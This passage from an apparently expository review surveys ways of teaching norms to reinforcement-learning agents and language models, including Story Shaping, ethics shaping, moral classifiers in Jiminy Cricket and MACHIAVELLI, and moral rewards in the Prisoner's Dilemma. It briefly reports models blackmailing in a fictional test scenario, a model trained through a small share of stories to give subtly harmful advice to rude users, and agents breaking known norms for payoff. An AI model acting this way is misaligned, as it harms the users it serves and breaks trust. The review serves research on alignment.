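The shaped agent's high commonsense scores don't show much. The main text of the paper defines the score as the intrinsic reward the agent collected, while an appendix lists points that the researchers set by hand. In 9:05, the agent gets 2 points for the shower and 2 for the Pop-Tart, which are the two things in the story. On either definition, the shaped agent scores well because it learned to do what its training rewarded. Human judgements are needed to show whether people find the result more sensible.

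The researchers recruited 30 people online, most of them unfamiliar with text games. Each person read the goal of a game and one transcript from each agent. They then chose which transcript showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, and which made it clearer why the agent acted as it did.

| Game | Question | Preferred shaped | Preferred unshaped | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
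| 9:05 | Common sense | 63.6% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Buying clothes | Common sense | 66.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| Getting medicine | Common sense | 53.9% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 9:05 | Understanding | 36.4% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Buying clothes | Understanding | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Getting medicine | Understanding | 46.2% | 38.5% | 15.4% |

The preference for the shaped agent on common sense was statistically significant in the first two games but not in the third. The percentages are consistent with only 11, 12 and 13 answers per game, so the result for 9:05 is seven people against one, with three undecided. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that the story changed the agent's behaviour in a way people notice and approve of.

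The shaped agent was not significantly easier to understand in any of the comparisons, and in 9:05 slightly more people chose the unshaped agent. Some judges said the shorter transcripts were easier to follow, which is reasonable because a character who follows an instruction to go to work needs little explanation.

The agent also gave up little by behaving well in these games. Showering delayed the final game score but never reduced it. Peng and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.9, so a 5-point win was worth about 2.7 points at the start if it came on step 7 and about 1.0 if it came on step 16. The story bonus was evidently large enough to make up for that delay. But the agent never had to choose between following the story and winning. In a harder version of 9:05, the bus might leave before the agent has time to shower, and the study doesn't show what the shaped agent would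 do then.

Another missing comparison is with an agent whose designer wrote a bonus for showering by hand. Using a story saves the designer from writing such bonuses, which matters more as the number of norms grows, but these small games had only two to four.

### Thieves, thugs and ChatGPT

In a fourth game, set in a fantasy town, Peng and colleagues used stories to give four agents different characters, and all four won every game. Another 29 people learned which character an agent was meant to be and read two transcripts, one from an agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on another's. They picked the right transcript 58% of the time for the thief, 63% for the adventurer, 65% for the bum and 73% for the thug. Otherwise they picked the wrong one or couldn't tell.

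In the thug's story, a man takes revenge on a watchmaker by killing him. The agent trained on this story was the most recognisable of the four. Story Shaping rewards an agent for doing whatever the narrator does, so it can teach murder as readily as personal hygiene, and someone has to choose the story carefully.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write stories from only a short description of each game. For the shopping trip, it suggested consulting the mall's directory, which the game didn't have. Agents trained on these stories still won every game. The 34 new judges again tended to see more common sense in these agents than in unshaped ones, by 71% to 14% in 9:05 and 63% to 25% in the shopping game. In the fantasy town, the preference was significant for the adventurer but not for the thief. The results also include a thug, but according to an appendix, ChatGPT would not write a story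 for that role because of the violence, so it is unclear where that story came from.

### What became of the idea

Members of the same group soon used the bonus for other purposes. In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) had one copy of ChatGPT question another that knew what winning a game required, such as a sword to kill a dragon. They turned the answers into a graph and rewarded the agent for matching it. In one game the agent found the best policy after about 10,000 training steps, compared with about 90,000 without the bonus. This bonus helped the agent learn the task, as a curiosity bonus does, but did not teach it a norm.

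Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023), in *Thespian*, trained a single agent to play both a thief and an adventurer, writing the rewards by hand to control the experiment more closely. An ordinary agent trained on both sets of rewards pursued all of them, whichever character it was supposed to be. The researchers solved this by giving the agent a learned cue for each character and a separate set of action scores. An agent that learns from several stories at once could have a similar problem if their narrators live by different norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews a different use of stories, which relies on a moral classifier instead of a graph and gives the agent a separate reward for normative behaviour.

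For language models, developers can add stories to the training text instead of using a graph and a reward. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated fiction about AI systems that follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Training a model on these stories and other documents about the constitution cut its rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had learned something more general than a list of events to copy.

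In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents, some of them fictional, about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations. On questions with one acceptable and one unacceptable option, these models chose the unacceptable one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. On questions drawn from sources that no document covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

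It is less clear how far this carries over to realistic work. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained one model on these documents and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly, then trained both to reason. The expected gap appeared on similar multiple-choice questions but disappeared in the average over tests in which the models acted as agents. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI clearly did better on only one conversational test, a blackmail scenario, so the findings from OpenAI and Anthropic conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI's experiment left out safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

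Stories in training text can also teach things that nobody intended. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, only a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, yet the model trained on those stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Story Shaping's graph of events would probably have missed that hint. That makes the graph a cruder way to teach, but it is easier to check because a designer can read through the triples before training starts.

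### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used records of behaviour instead of stories. To build a shopping robot that also helps lost children, a designer could record many people shopping well and kindly, but such data are expensive, and records of people going about their own business are much cheaper. Wu and Lin assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Joggers, shoppers and people out for a stroll have different goals, so if they all avoid the same action, the likely reason is a shared norm.

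The method estimates from these records how likely people are to take each action a in each state s. Call this probability q(a|s), and the agent's own probability p(a|s). The gap between the two is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical:

D = Σₐ p(a|s) ln [p(a|s) / q(a|s)]

The agent then receives an extra reward H on top of the task reward:

| When the agent takes action a in state s | Extra reward H |
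|---|---|
| The agent is more likely than people to take a, and q(a∣s) is below a low threshold τₙ | −cₙD |
| The agent is less likely than people to take a, and q(a∣s) is above a high threshold τₚ | +cₚD |
| Any other case | 0 |

The first row covers things people almost never do, such as hurting someone, and the second covers things they nearly always do, such as stopping for an injured person. The weights cₙ and cₚ set how much each case matters. The agent follows only its task reward between the thresholds, where people's behaviour varies.

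In the garden, suppose people cut across the flower bed 2% of the time, and a half-trained robot does so 90% of the time. Then D is about 3.2. With τₙ at 0.05 and cₙ at 1, the penalty for stepping into the bed is 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3 that the short cut saves, so the robot learns to use the path more. But by the time it crosses the bed only 10% of the time, D has fallen to 0.08, and the short cut is worth taking again. The penalty shrinks as the robot's behaviour approaches people's, while the short cut still saves 3 points. To keep the robot at 10% by the penalty alone, the designer would need a cₙ of about 36. Wu and Lin tuned both weights and reported the best results, so their experiments don't show how serious this problem is when the weights are badly chosen.

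They tested the method in three simulated scenarios. In the first, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other move. Of the 16 babies on the floor, five are crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and entering a quiet one's hurts it, but the task reward covers neither. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has plenty of freedom to take the babies into account without making a longer trip. With ethics shaping, it hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, because they responded only to babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan a route.

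The other two scenarios take place on a busy road. In one, a car that loses 20 points for a collision must also avoid injured cats, which stand in for any vulnerable creature on the road. Shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. In the other, the car can rescue elderly people with dementia by driving to where they are standing. Shaping led the car to rescue many more of them but slightly reduced its reward. These scenarios are harder than the Story Shaping games in one respect, because the car sometimes has to choose between hitting a cat and hitting another car.

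However, Wu and Lin generated all of the "human" data with simple programs that moved partly at random and followed ethical rules. The simulated people in the milk scenario, for example, avoided quiet babies with a probability of 0.95. Those in the cat scenario put avoiding the cats ahead of avoiding collisions, a priority that few passengers would share. The experiments show that an agent can pick up norms from data that contain them, but because the researchers put the norms in the data, they can't test the assumption that ordinary behaviour contains them.

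Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) questioned that assumption in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*. People drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy, and somebody would have to inspect a large dataset to find out how much of this behaviour it contains. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the formula can reward the agent for speeding too. It can also penalise harmless behaviour for being unusual. Chaput and colleagues added that when norms change, the designer would probably have to collect new data and train the agent again. Wu and Lin had proposed keeping a running record of recent behaviour so that old norms drop out, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

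Weak comparisons are common in this field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that research teams rarely share test settings and generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. Story Shaping and ethics shaping likewise each beat an agent with no information about norms, but neither study compared its method with another way of supplying that information.

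### Learning from real behaviour

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) tests a similar idea with recordings of real driving. Its method first trains a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trains a second policy by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the first. Because the penalty has no thresholds, it discourages any departure from human driving, and the agent learns conventions and habits along with any ethical norms.

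Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested this idea on a much larger scale, with about 60 years of simulated driving. The task reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Among recorded human traffic, cars trained on that reward alone caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7%, although the cars then left the road in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. An earlier system had needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the new car, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to it on a real road. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence than the experiment with simulated babies that a small amount of ordinary behaviour can supply norms that the task reward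 omits.

Other researchers have used human data to set the weights. *MORAL* (2022) presents a method that learns several reward functions from expert demonstrations, then uses people's preferences between outcomes to decide how to trade one norm off against another. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) used human data to set the size of a "guilt" penalty in a game with a safe and a risky option. The resulting agent chose the safe option in 45.9% of rounds, closer to the study's human benchmark of 48.4% than the other penalty settings tested. However, an agent can match that overall rate without choosing the safe option on the same occasions as people do.

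## Moral classifiers that adjust the reward or the action

Researchers train a moral classifier once on general examples of good and bad conduct, and it can then classify any action the agent is about to take, as long as somebody can describe that action in words. It doesn't need records of people in the agent's own situation, as ethics shaping does, or a story for each game, as Story Shaping does. Its output can change either the reward the agent learns from or the action the agent picks.

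### Where the judgement enters

Let f(a) be the classifier's score for how immoral action a is, and let τ be the threshold above which an action counts as a violation. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty p after the agent has acted:

r′ = r − p · 1[f(a) > τ]

The term in brackets equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns from r′ as it would from any other reward.

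Policy shaping leaves the reward alone and lowers the value of a forbidden action just before the agent chooses. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used this formula:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Q(c, a) is the return the agent expects from action a in context c, and γ is the strength of the filter (not the discount factor, which has the same symbol). They set γ to 10, which they describe as large enough to effectively ban the action. Their agent samples actions with probability proportional to e^Q, so it usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes tries others.

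At the garden gate, stepping into the flower bed is worth 6 to the parcel robot and taking the path is worth 3. Under this rule, the robot steps into the bed about 95% of the time. If a classifier flags the step, policy shaping cuts its value to −4, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5 for reward shaping. Even if the classifier flagged all four steps of the short route, the penalties would lower the route's return only from 6 to 4, and the robot would still learn to prefer the short route to the path.

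### A classifier trained on a comic strip

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier from earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children manners. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the right thing, so the text is already labelled. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the strip and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text. The researchers called it a normative prior because it biases the agent towards accepted behaviour before the agent has learned anything about the task.

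For each described action the classifier produces two numbers, L₊ for its confidence that the action is acceptable and L₋ for its confidence that it isn't. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

| Variant | What it changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos | The task reward R | R × L₊ |
| GG-mix | The task reward R | R × (L₊ − L₋) |
| GG-shaped | The agent's score S for each available action | S × (L₊ − L₋) |

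They tested the variants in small text worlds. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or take longer by doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrendering. An agent trained on the task reward alone favoured the violent route because it was shorter. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, while GG-shaped favoured it less consistently.

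This ranking reversed in Clerk World. The agent works in a small post office and earns a reward for finding and stamping forms. It can also help customers and a coworker, but each time it does, one randomly chosen form stops giving a reward. The ordinary agent learned not to help anyone, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped, and only GG-shaped kept helping.

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. The formulas point to a more basic reason. GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the task reward by the judgement, and helping a customer has a task reward of zero, so the product is zero however warmly the classifier approves. GG-shaped multiplies the agent's score for the action instead. Suppose the agent scores stamping at 2 and helping at 1.5, and the classifier's margins are 0.4 and 0.9. The new scores are 0.8 and 1.35, so helping now comes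 out ahead. (The formula has an oddity of its own: if the agent's score is negative, a more favourable judgement pushes it lower.)

GG-shaped earned only about 40% of the best task score observed in Clerk World. The method doesn't determine how much task score an agent should give up to behave well. The designer can adjust this by scaling the classifier's output, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a penalty weight. Some of the loss didn't make the agent more helpful, since the task score dropped late in training without a matching rise in normative actions. The measure of normative actions was also broad, counting any available action that wasn't part of the shortest solution and didn't cause failure, which could include some pointless ones.

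### The wording of an action

A text classifier rates the description of an action, so rewording the description can change the rating. To avoid picking descriptions that suited their own method, Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 online workers to write them and used three for each action. Averaged over the three, the classifier's confidence was 0.345 that annoying one's teammates was acceptable and 0.218 that it wasn't. For walking north, the figures were 0.274 and 0.310. The classifier therefore rated annoying teammates as more acceptable than walking north, and it rated shooting the robbers as acceptable by a narrow margin.

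The researchers then trained GG-mix in Superhero World with one set of phrases at a time, keeping the game and the learning method the same. With two of the three sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier got some actions backwards, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones.

A classifier that gave more consistent answers would remove this problem, but it might be consistently wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes language models trained by generating competing arguments about moral dilemmas, with each model judging its own arguments in a tournament. After training, the models changed their answers about half as often when only the presentation of a question changed. However, they also became more likely to accept a question's framing, and their moral judgements became less accurate.

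### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues used 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, whereas the comic-strip experiment used worlds with a handful of rooms, whose designers had built in the moral choices. A group of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every morally significant action. They recorded whether each action was good or bad, whether it affected the player or somebody else, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing is a 1, theft a 2 and killing a 3. They labeled an action bad if it had a bad aspect, even if the circumstances could justify it. The researchers named the benchmark Jiminy Cricket.

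Infocom's games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned a reward were immoral. In one case, the player gains points for gruesomely killing a lizard, while in another, helping an old man earns nothing.

The baseline agent uses a small language model to suggest possible commands and Q-learning to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements. It sees only the word "I" followed by the command, so "I take lamp" looks the same whether the lamp belongs to the player or to a stranger. For comparison, they also replaced the classifier with an oracle that reads the students' labels directly. Each agent played every game from five different starting points:

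| Agent | Immorality per episode | Percent of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Classifier in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Classifier in the policy | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Oracle in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Oracle in the policy | 0.13 | 3.52 |

Immorality here is the summed severity of everything the agent did to harm others. Adding the classifier to the policy reduced it by 39%. The paper's text gives a 64% reduction, which the table doesn't support. This looks like an arithmetic error, because the baseline's score is about 64% higher than the filtered agent's.

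The classifier was weak, answering only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. Given one immoral command and one harmless command from the games, it would rate the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of harmless commands. They also tried subtracting 10 times the classifier's probability, with no threshold. This did worse on both immorality (2.42) and completion (3.08%), because every harmless action then carried a small and fairly arbitrary penalty.

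None of these agents got even 4% of the available points, and they rarely reached the parts of the game where acting morally would conflict with scoring. Their nearly equal completion figures are therefore weak evidence that good behaviour doesn't reduce completion. The expert walkthroughs, which finish every game and include few unnecessary immoral actions, have an average immorality of 14.12, so a perfect filter would presumably make some of these games impossible to win. That may be the right outcome, but the experiment couldn't measure the resulting loss in completion.

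### Why the oracle helps far more in the policy

Applying the moral judgement to the policy instead of the reward lowered immorality by 0.25 with the classifier and by 1.13 with the oracle. The imperfect classifier misses many bad actions, which go unpenalised either way. The oracle misses none, so its reduction comes from banning bad actions instead of only discouraging them.

A penalty of 0.5 is subtracted from the game's own points, so the agent still gains by stealing anything worth more than half a point. The agent also has to steal before it can receive the penalty, then learn which other situations are similar, all within 15,000 training steps. A filter in the policy works the first time, in every situation, without any learning. Even with the weak classifier, the filtered agent behaved better than the baseline throughout training.

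However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the moral judgement is applied, because the penalty was 0.5 in the reward and 10 in the policy. A larger penalty in the reward might have narrowed the gap. The oracle in the policy also has a kind of foresight, since Sagar describes it in *Patronus* as scoring the states that the candidate actions would lead to. A robot in a real garden can't look up moral labels for states it hasn't reached yet.

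Reward shaping has an advantage here because the training system computes the reward after the action, when the consequences are visible. A filter that reads only the words "open the gate" will allow the action because it sounds harmless. If a dog then runs into the road, the training system can still apply a penalty, and Q-learning will pass it back to the decision to open the gate. The same mechanism can teach an agent to avoid situations in which every option is bad. A filter considers one action at a time, so it can let an agent enter a situation where no acceptable action remains. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the oracle-filtered agent's remaining 0.13 to cases the agent couldn't avoid.

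They recommended combining the two methods for this reason. Their reward-shaping agent didn't get the benefit when it used the classifier, because the classifier still judged only the command.

### GALAD and the list of options

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, moved the judgement to an earlier point, the list of commands the agent considers. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a model that had learned from 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, and running it at every step of every game would have taken too much computing power. They used it only once, to weight the examples from which a model about a hundredth of the size learned to suggest commands:

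loss = λ(1 − P(bad)) × ordinary loss

If Delphi rates a command as 90% likely to be bad, that example counts a tenth as much as a blameless one. The small model learns to suggest such commands less often, and the agent then trains on the game's reward as usual.

GALAD's harm score was 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the policy-shaping agent of Hendrycks and colleagues, and its completion rate was slightly higher, at 3.76% against 3.39%. (These harm scores ignore severity, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.) Adding reward shaping to GALAD raised harm to 1.53 and cut completion to 2.45%. Adding policy shaping instead raised harm to 1.33 and cut completion to 3.54%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that training is harder when an agent must learn a task and obey a noisy moral signal at the same time. But both additions used a smaller judge than Delphi. When they used the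 benchmark's own labels for policy shaping, harm fell to 0.45 with completion at 3.52%, so a good enough judge is still useful when the agent chooses an action.

To check the labels, they also had crowd workers read 210 scenes in context. The workers agreed with the students 67% of the time on whether the action was good or bad. An agent that satisfies the oracle perfectly therefore follows one group's interpretation of the source code, and many other people would disagree with that interpretation in particular cases.

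### MACHIAVELLI and filters added after training

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, has 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other kinds of harm. Its creators reused policy shaping during training under the name "artificial conscience". Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, asked whether a filter could work on an agent that had already finished training. They mixed two sets of action probabilities:

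π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent comes from an agent trained only to score points. P_classifier favours actions that a classifier thinks are free of one chosen fault, such as deception. Their classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy. The results cover ten games, with violations scaled so that random play scores 100:

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | All violations | Deception |
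|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Filter after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Filter after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |

Mujtaba and colleagues present the later filter as the better method. It suppresses the fault it targets more effectively and doesn't require retraining the agent, but the case for it is weak on total violations. The artificial conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept most of the points, whereas the filter at α = 0.5 lost nearly half the points and only matched random play on violations. But the totals are a little unfair to the filter because they average over agents that each targeted only one fault.

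The mixture also can't ban an action unless α is 1. If the agent would take an action 90% of the time, then at α = 0.5 the agent will still take it at least 45% of the time, even if the classifier gives it zero probability. Subtracting 10 from the action's value would nearly always have stopped it.

Suppressing one fault can encourage another. In these games the alternative to killing somebody is often to deceive them, and agents that did less of one tended to do more of the other. When the researchers reversed the filter to favour violations, agents trained with an artificial conscience killed and deceived almost as much as agents trained without one.

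### Stronger judges and stronger players

Sagar used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, to label scenes from five Jiminy Cricket games on five dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A weighted sum of these labels then adjusted the value of each action, again with a strength of 10. For each percent of a game completed, the agent collected 0.03 points of vice, compared with 0.09 for an agent with no filter. An agent using the 2021 classifier did no better than the unfiltered agent, at 0.10, and completed less of the games.

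The comparison favours the new method because the same labels both steered the agent and scored it. When Sagar checked 150 of the labels, 19.3% were completely wrong. In the game Enchanter, for instance, a player who tries to enter a dangerous area gets a warning, and the model labelled the warning as an act of care. Since labelling an action as good raises its value, the agents could raise their moral scores by walking towards danger.

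*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets the designer choose a tolerable rate of violations instead of a fixed strength for the filter. Overseers score each available action from 0 to 10, and the method adjusts the weight of those scores during the game. In one MACHIAVELLI game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to actual rates of 6.1%, 8.2% and 12.0%. This control is useful, although the method missed the strictest target. The method also needs a safe default action in every situation. The researchers took these defaults from the benchmark's own labels, which an agent outside the benchmark wouldn't have.

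The players have improved even more than the judges. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, gave the 25 Infocom games to general-purpose language models, with no moral filter and up to 500 steps per game. These are the results without hints:

| Model | Progress through the games | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 19.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 30.4 |
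| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 |

The researchers measured progress by milestones instead of game points and allowed longer episodes, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2021. But the models clearly got far enough to reach the conflicts that earlier agents never did. Some of their harm probably came from making progress, since the winning routes include immoral actions. Progress can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 and o3 got almost equally far and Grok 4 did over 60% more harm. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create TextQuests, includes both its harm score and MACHIAVELLI in a set of risk tests for leading models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

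## Rewards for moral behaviour in language models

The models that played TextQuests didn't need a classifier to recognise that killing is wrong. But a model that can recognise a norm may still break it to reach its goal, as the agents in Unfinished-Bench did. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language models played repeated games in which moral norms conflicted with their payoff. They often failed to follow the norms even when the moral context was explicit, particularly when following them reduced their payoff.

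Designers can reward the model for acting on a norm it already knows. They either write the norm as a formula based on actions and results, or write it in ordinary language and have a second model judge whether each response follows it.

### Two moral theories as formulas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote formulas for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The model's points come first in this table:

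| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The model gets one more point in that round by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of 3.

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it keeps to a rule. Utilitarianism judges it by how much good it does for everyone affected. The researchers turned each theory into a reward. If m and o are the points that the model and its opponent score in the current round, then:

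Deontological reward = −ξ if the model defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0

Utilitarian reward = m + o

They set ξ to 3. They also tried a selfish reward, which is m alone, and a combined reward, which is m minus the deontological charge. In every version, the model received a penalty of 6 for any answer other than the two permitted actions.

Suppose both players cooperated in the previous round and the opponent is about to cooperate again:

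| Reward | If the model cooperates | If the model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Combined | 3 | 1 |

Only the selfish reward favours defecting. The combined reward favours cooperating because the penalty of 3 is larger than the one point gained by defecting. If the opponent had defected in the previous round, the deontological reward would be 0 for either choice, so it would encourage neither forgiveness nor retaliation.

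### What the model learned

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google with about two billion parameters. Its prompt gave the table of points and the moves from the previous round. The prompt called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model wouldn't repeat what it had already learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whichever reward the researchers were using, the prompt also asked for the action that would achieve the highest possible score, so the deontological and utilitarian rewards had to overcome that instruction.

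Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds each. The opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect, which is a poor strategy even for a selfish player. If its tit-for-tat opponent starts by cooperating, five rounds of cooperation earn 15 points, while five rounds of defection earn 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The model had evidently learned to maximise its points in the current round, so the experiment tests single choices more than long-term strategy.

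With the deontological reward, the model almost completely stopped defecting against opponents who had just cooperated. During training it also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the reward didn't require. The utilitarian reward led to steady mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided breaking the norm. Results were similar when two models trained against each other, except that the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

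The researchers also trained a model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral one for another 500. It became more cooperative after the switch, but ended training less cooperative than models trained on a moral reward throughout. The improvement is encouraging for developers who want to correct an existing model.

We can't tell from the study by Tennant and colleagues whether training worked better than telling the model which value to follow. Telling it is the obvious alternative, since the problem is getting a model to act on what it knows. The researchers tried this with the untrained model, but the model mostly failed to give one of the two permitted answers.

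### Transfer to other games

The researchers then tested the trained models on four other two-player games with different points and new action names. The deontological model still almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. The utilitarian model kept cooperating in every game, even in one where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. Its reward formula would have given 8 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. Always cooperating had been enough to do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model seems to have learned to do that instead of maximising the players' combined points.

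A similar problem appeared when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". The selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked selfish, because each kept choosing the name it had learned. The selfish model also looked more cooperative than the moral ones when the researchers used new names but reversed both the rows and the columns of the points table. In a test without points, about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, the models' choices were closer to random and leaned only slightly in the direction of their training.

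Tennant and colleagues show that a small model can reliably learn a rule within one format. This is narrower than their claim that moral rewards are a promising general solution. Their results also show a limit to the transparency of such rewards. Anyone can read the utilitarian formula, but readers can't tell from it that the model trained on it will cooperate when cooperation makes everyone worse off.

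Later work has tested transfer in more varied settings. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to align a model's reasoning about written dilemmas with a chosen moral theory. The deontological model's alignment score rose by 0.450, to 0.657, on dilemmas unlike those in training. Training also worked for utilitarianism but was harder for virtue ethics, which judges character instead of rules or outcomes.

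*Pedagogical Games* found that training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, could reduce a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. Only repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, had this effect. Two-player games of reciprocity, the type that Tennant and colleagues had used, didn't. The games also had to match the model's ability. Moral habits can evidently spread well beyond the training game, but a designer may have to experiment to find a game that works.

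A moral formula can also guide training without serving as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a selfish player and a morally motivated one, then trained copies of GPT-4o to imitate them. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning and keeps the values just as explicit, but it also works only where someone can calculate the right answer.

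### Combining fixed and learned rewards

Few everyday requests come with a predefined scoring system, so developers of language models have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method can cover any subject and can teach norms that nobody could write as a formula, such as not sounding condescending. But nobody can determine the reward model's values by inspecting it, and those values depend on who compared the responses.

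*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods of moral alignment on a continuum from hand-written rules to values learned entirely from data. Rules are easy to inspect and regulate, but they are hard to define for every situation and can contradict one another. The researchers cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still because moving either way risks breaking one of its laws, leaving its human colleagues in danger. Learned values can adapt and can include preferences people never stated, but they come without guarantees, and an attacker can corrupt the data. Intrinsic moral rewards fall in between because a person states the principle and the agent learns by trial and error how to follow it.

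One advantage of a written formula is that a designer can find some of its flaws before training anything. Tennant and colleagues include a reward for equality:

1 − |m − o| / (m + o)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this reward is 0 when one player exploits the other and 1 when both score the same. Mutual defection, at 1 point each, therefore earns the same reward as mutual cooperation, at 3 points each. The same problem would be much harder to detect in a learned reward model.

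Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, argue for combining fixed intrinsic rewards, which would provide a transparent foundation of values, with learned reward models, which would adapt the agent to particular users' moral preferences. They acknowledge that intrinsic rewards alone are too simple and inflexible for this.

The division of labour is sensible, but a user's preferences will sometimes conflict with the fixed values. If the designer simply adds the two rewards, a strong enough preference can outweigh a fixed value. The designer would also have to choose the fixed values, a question the 2023 paper deliberately sets aside.

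### From written principles to a score

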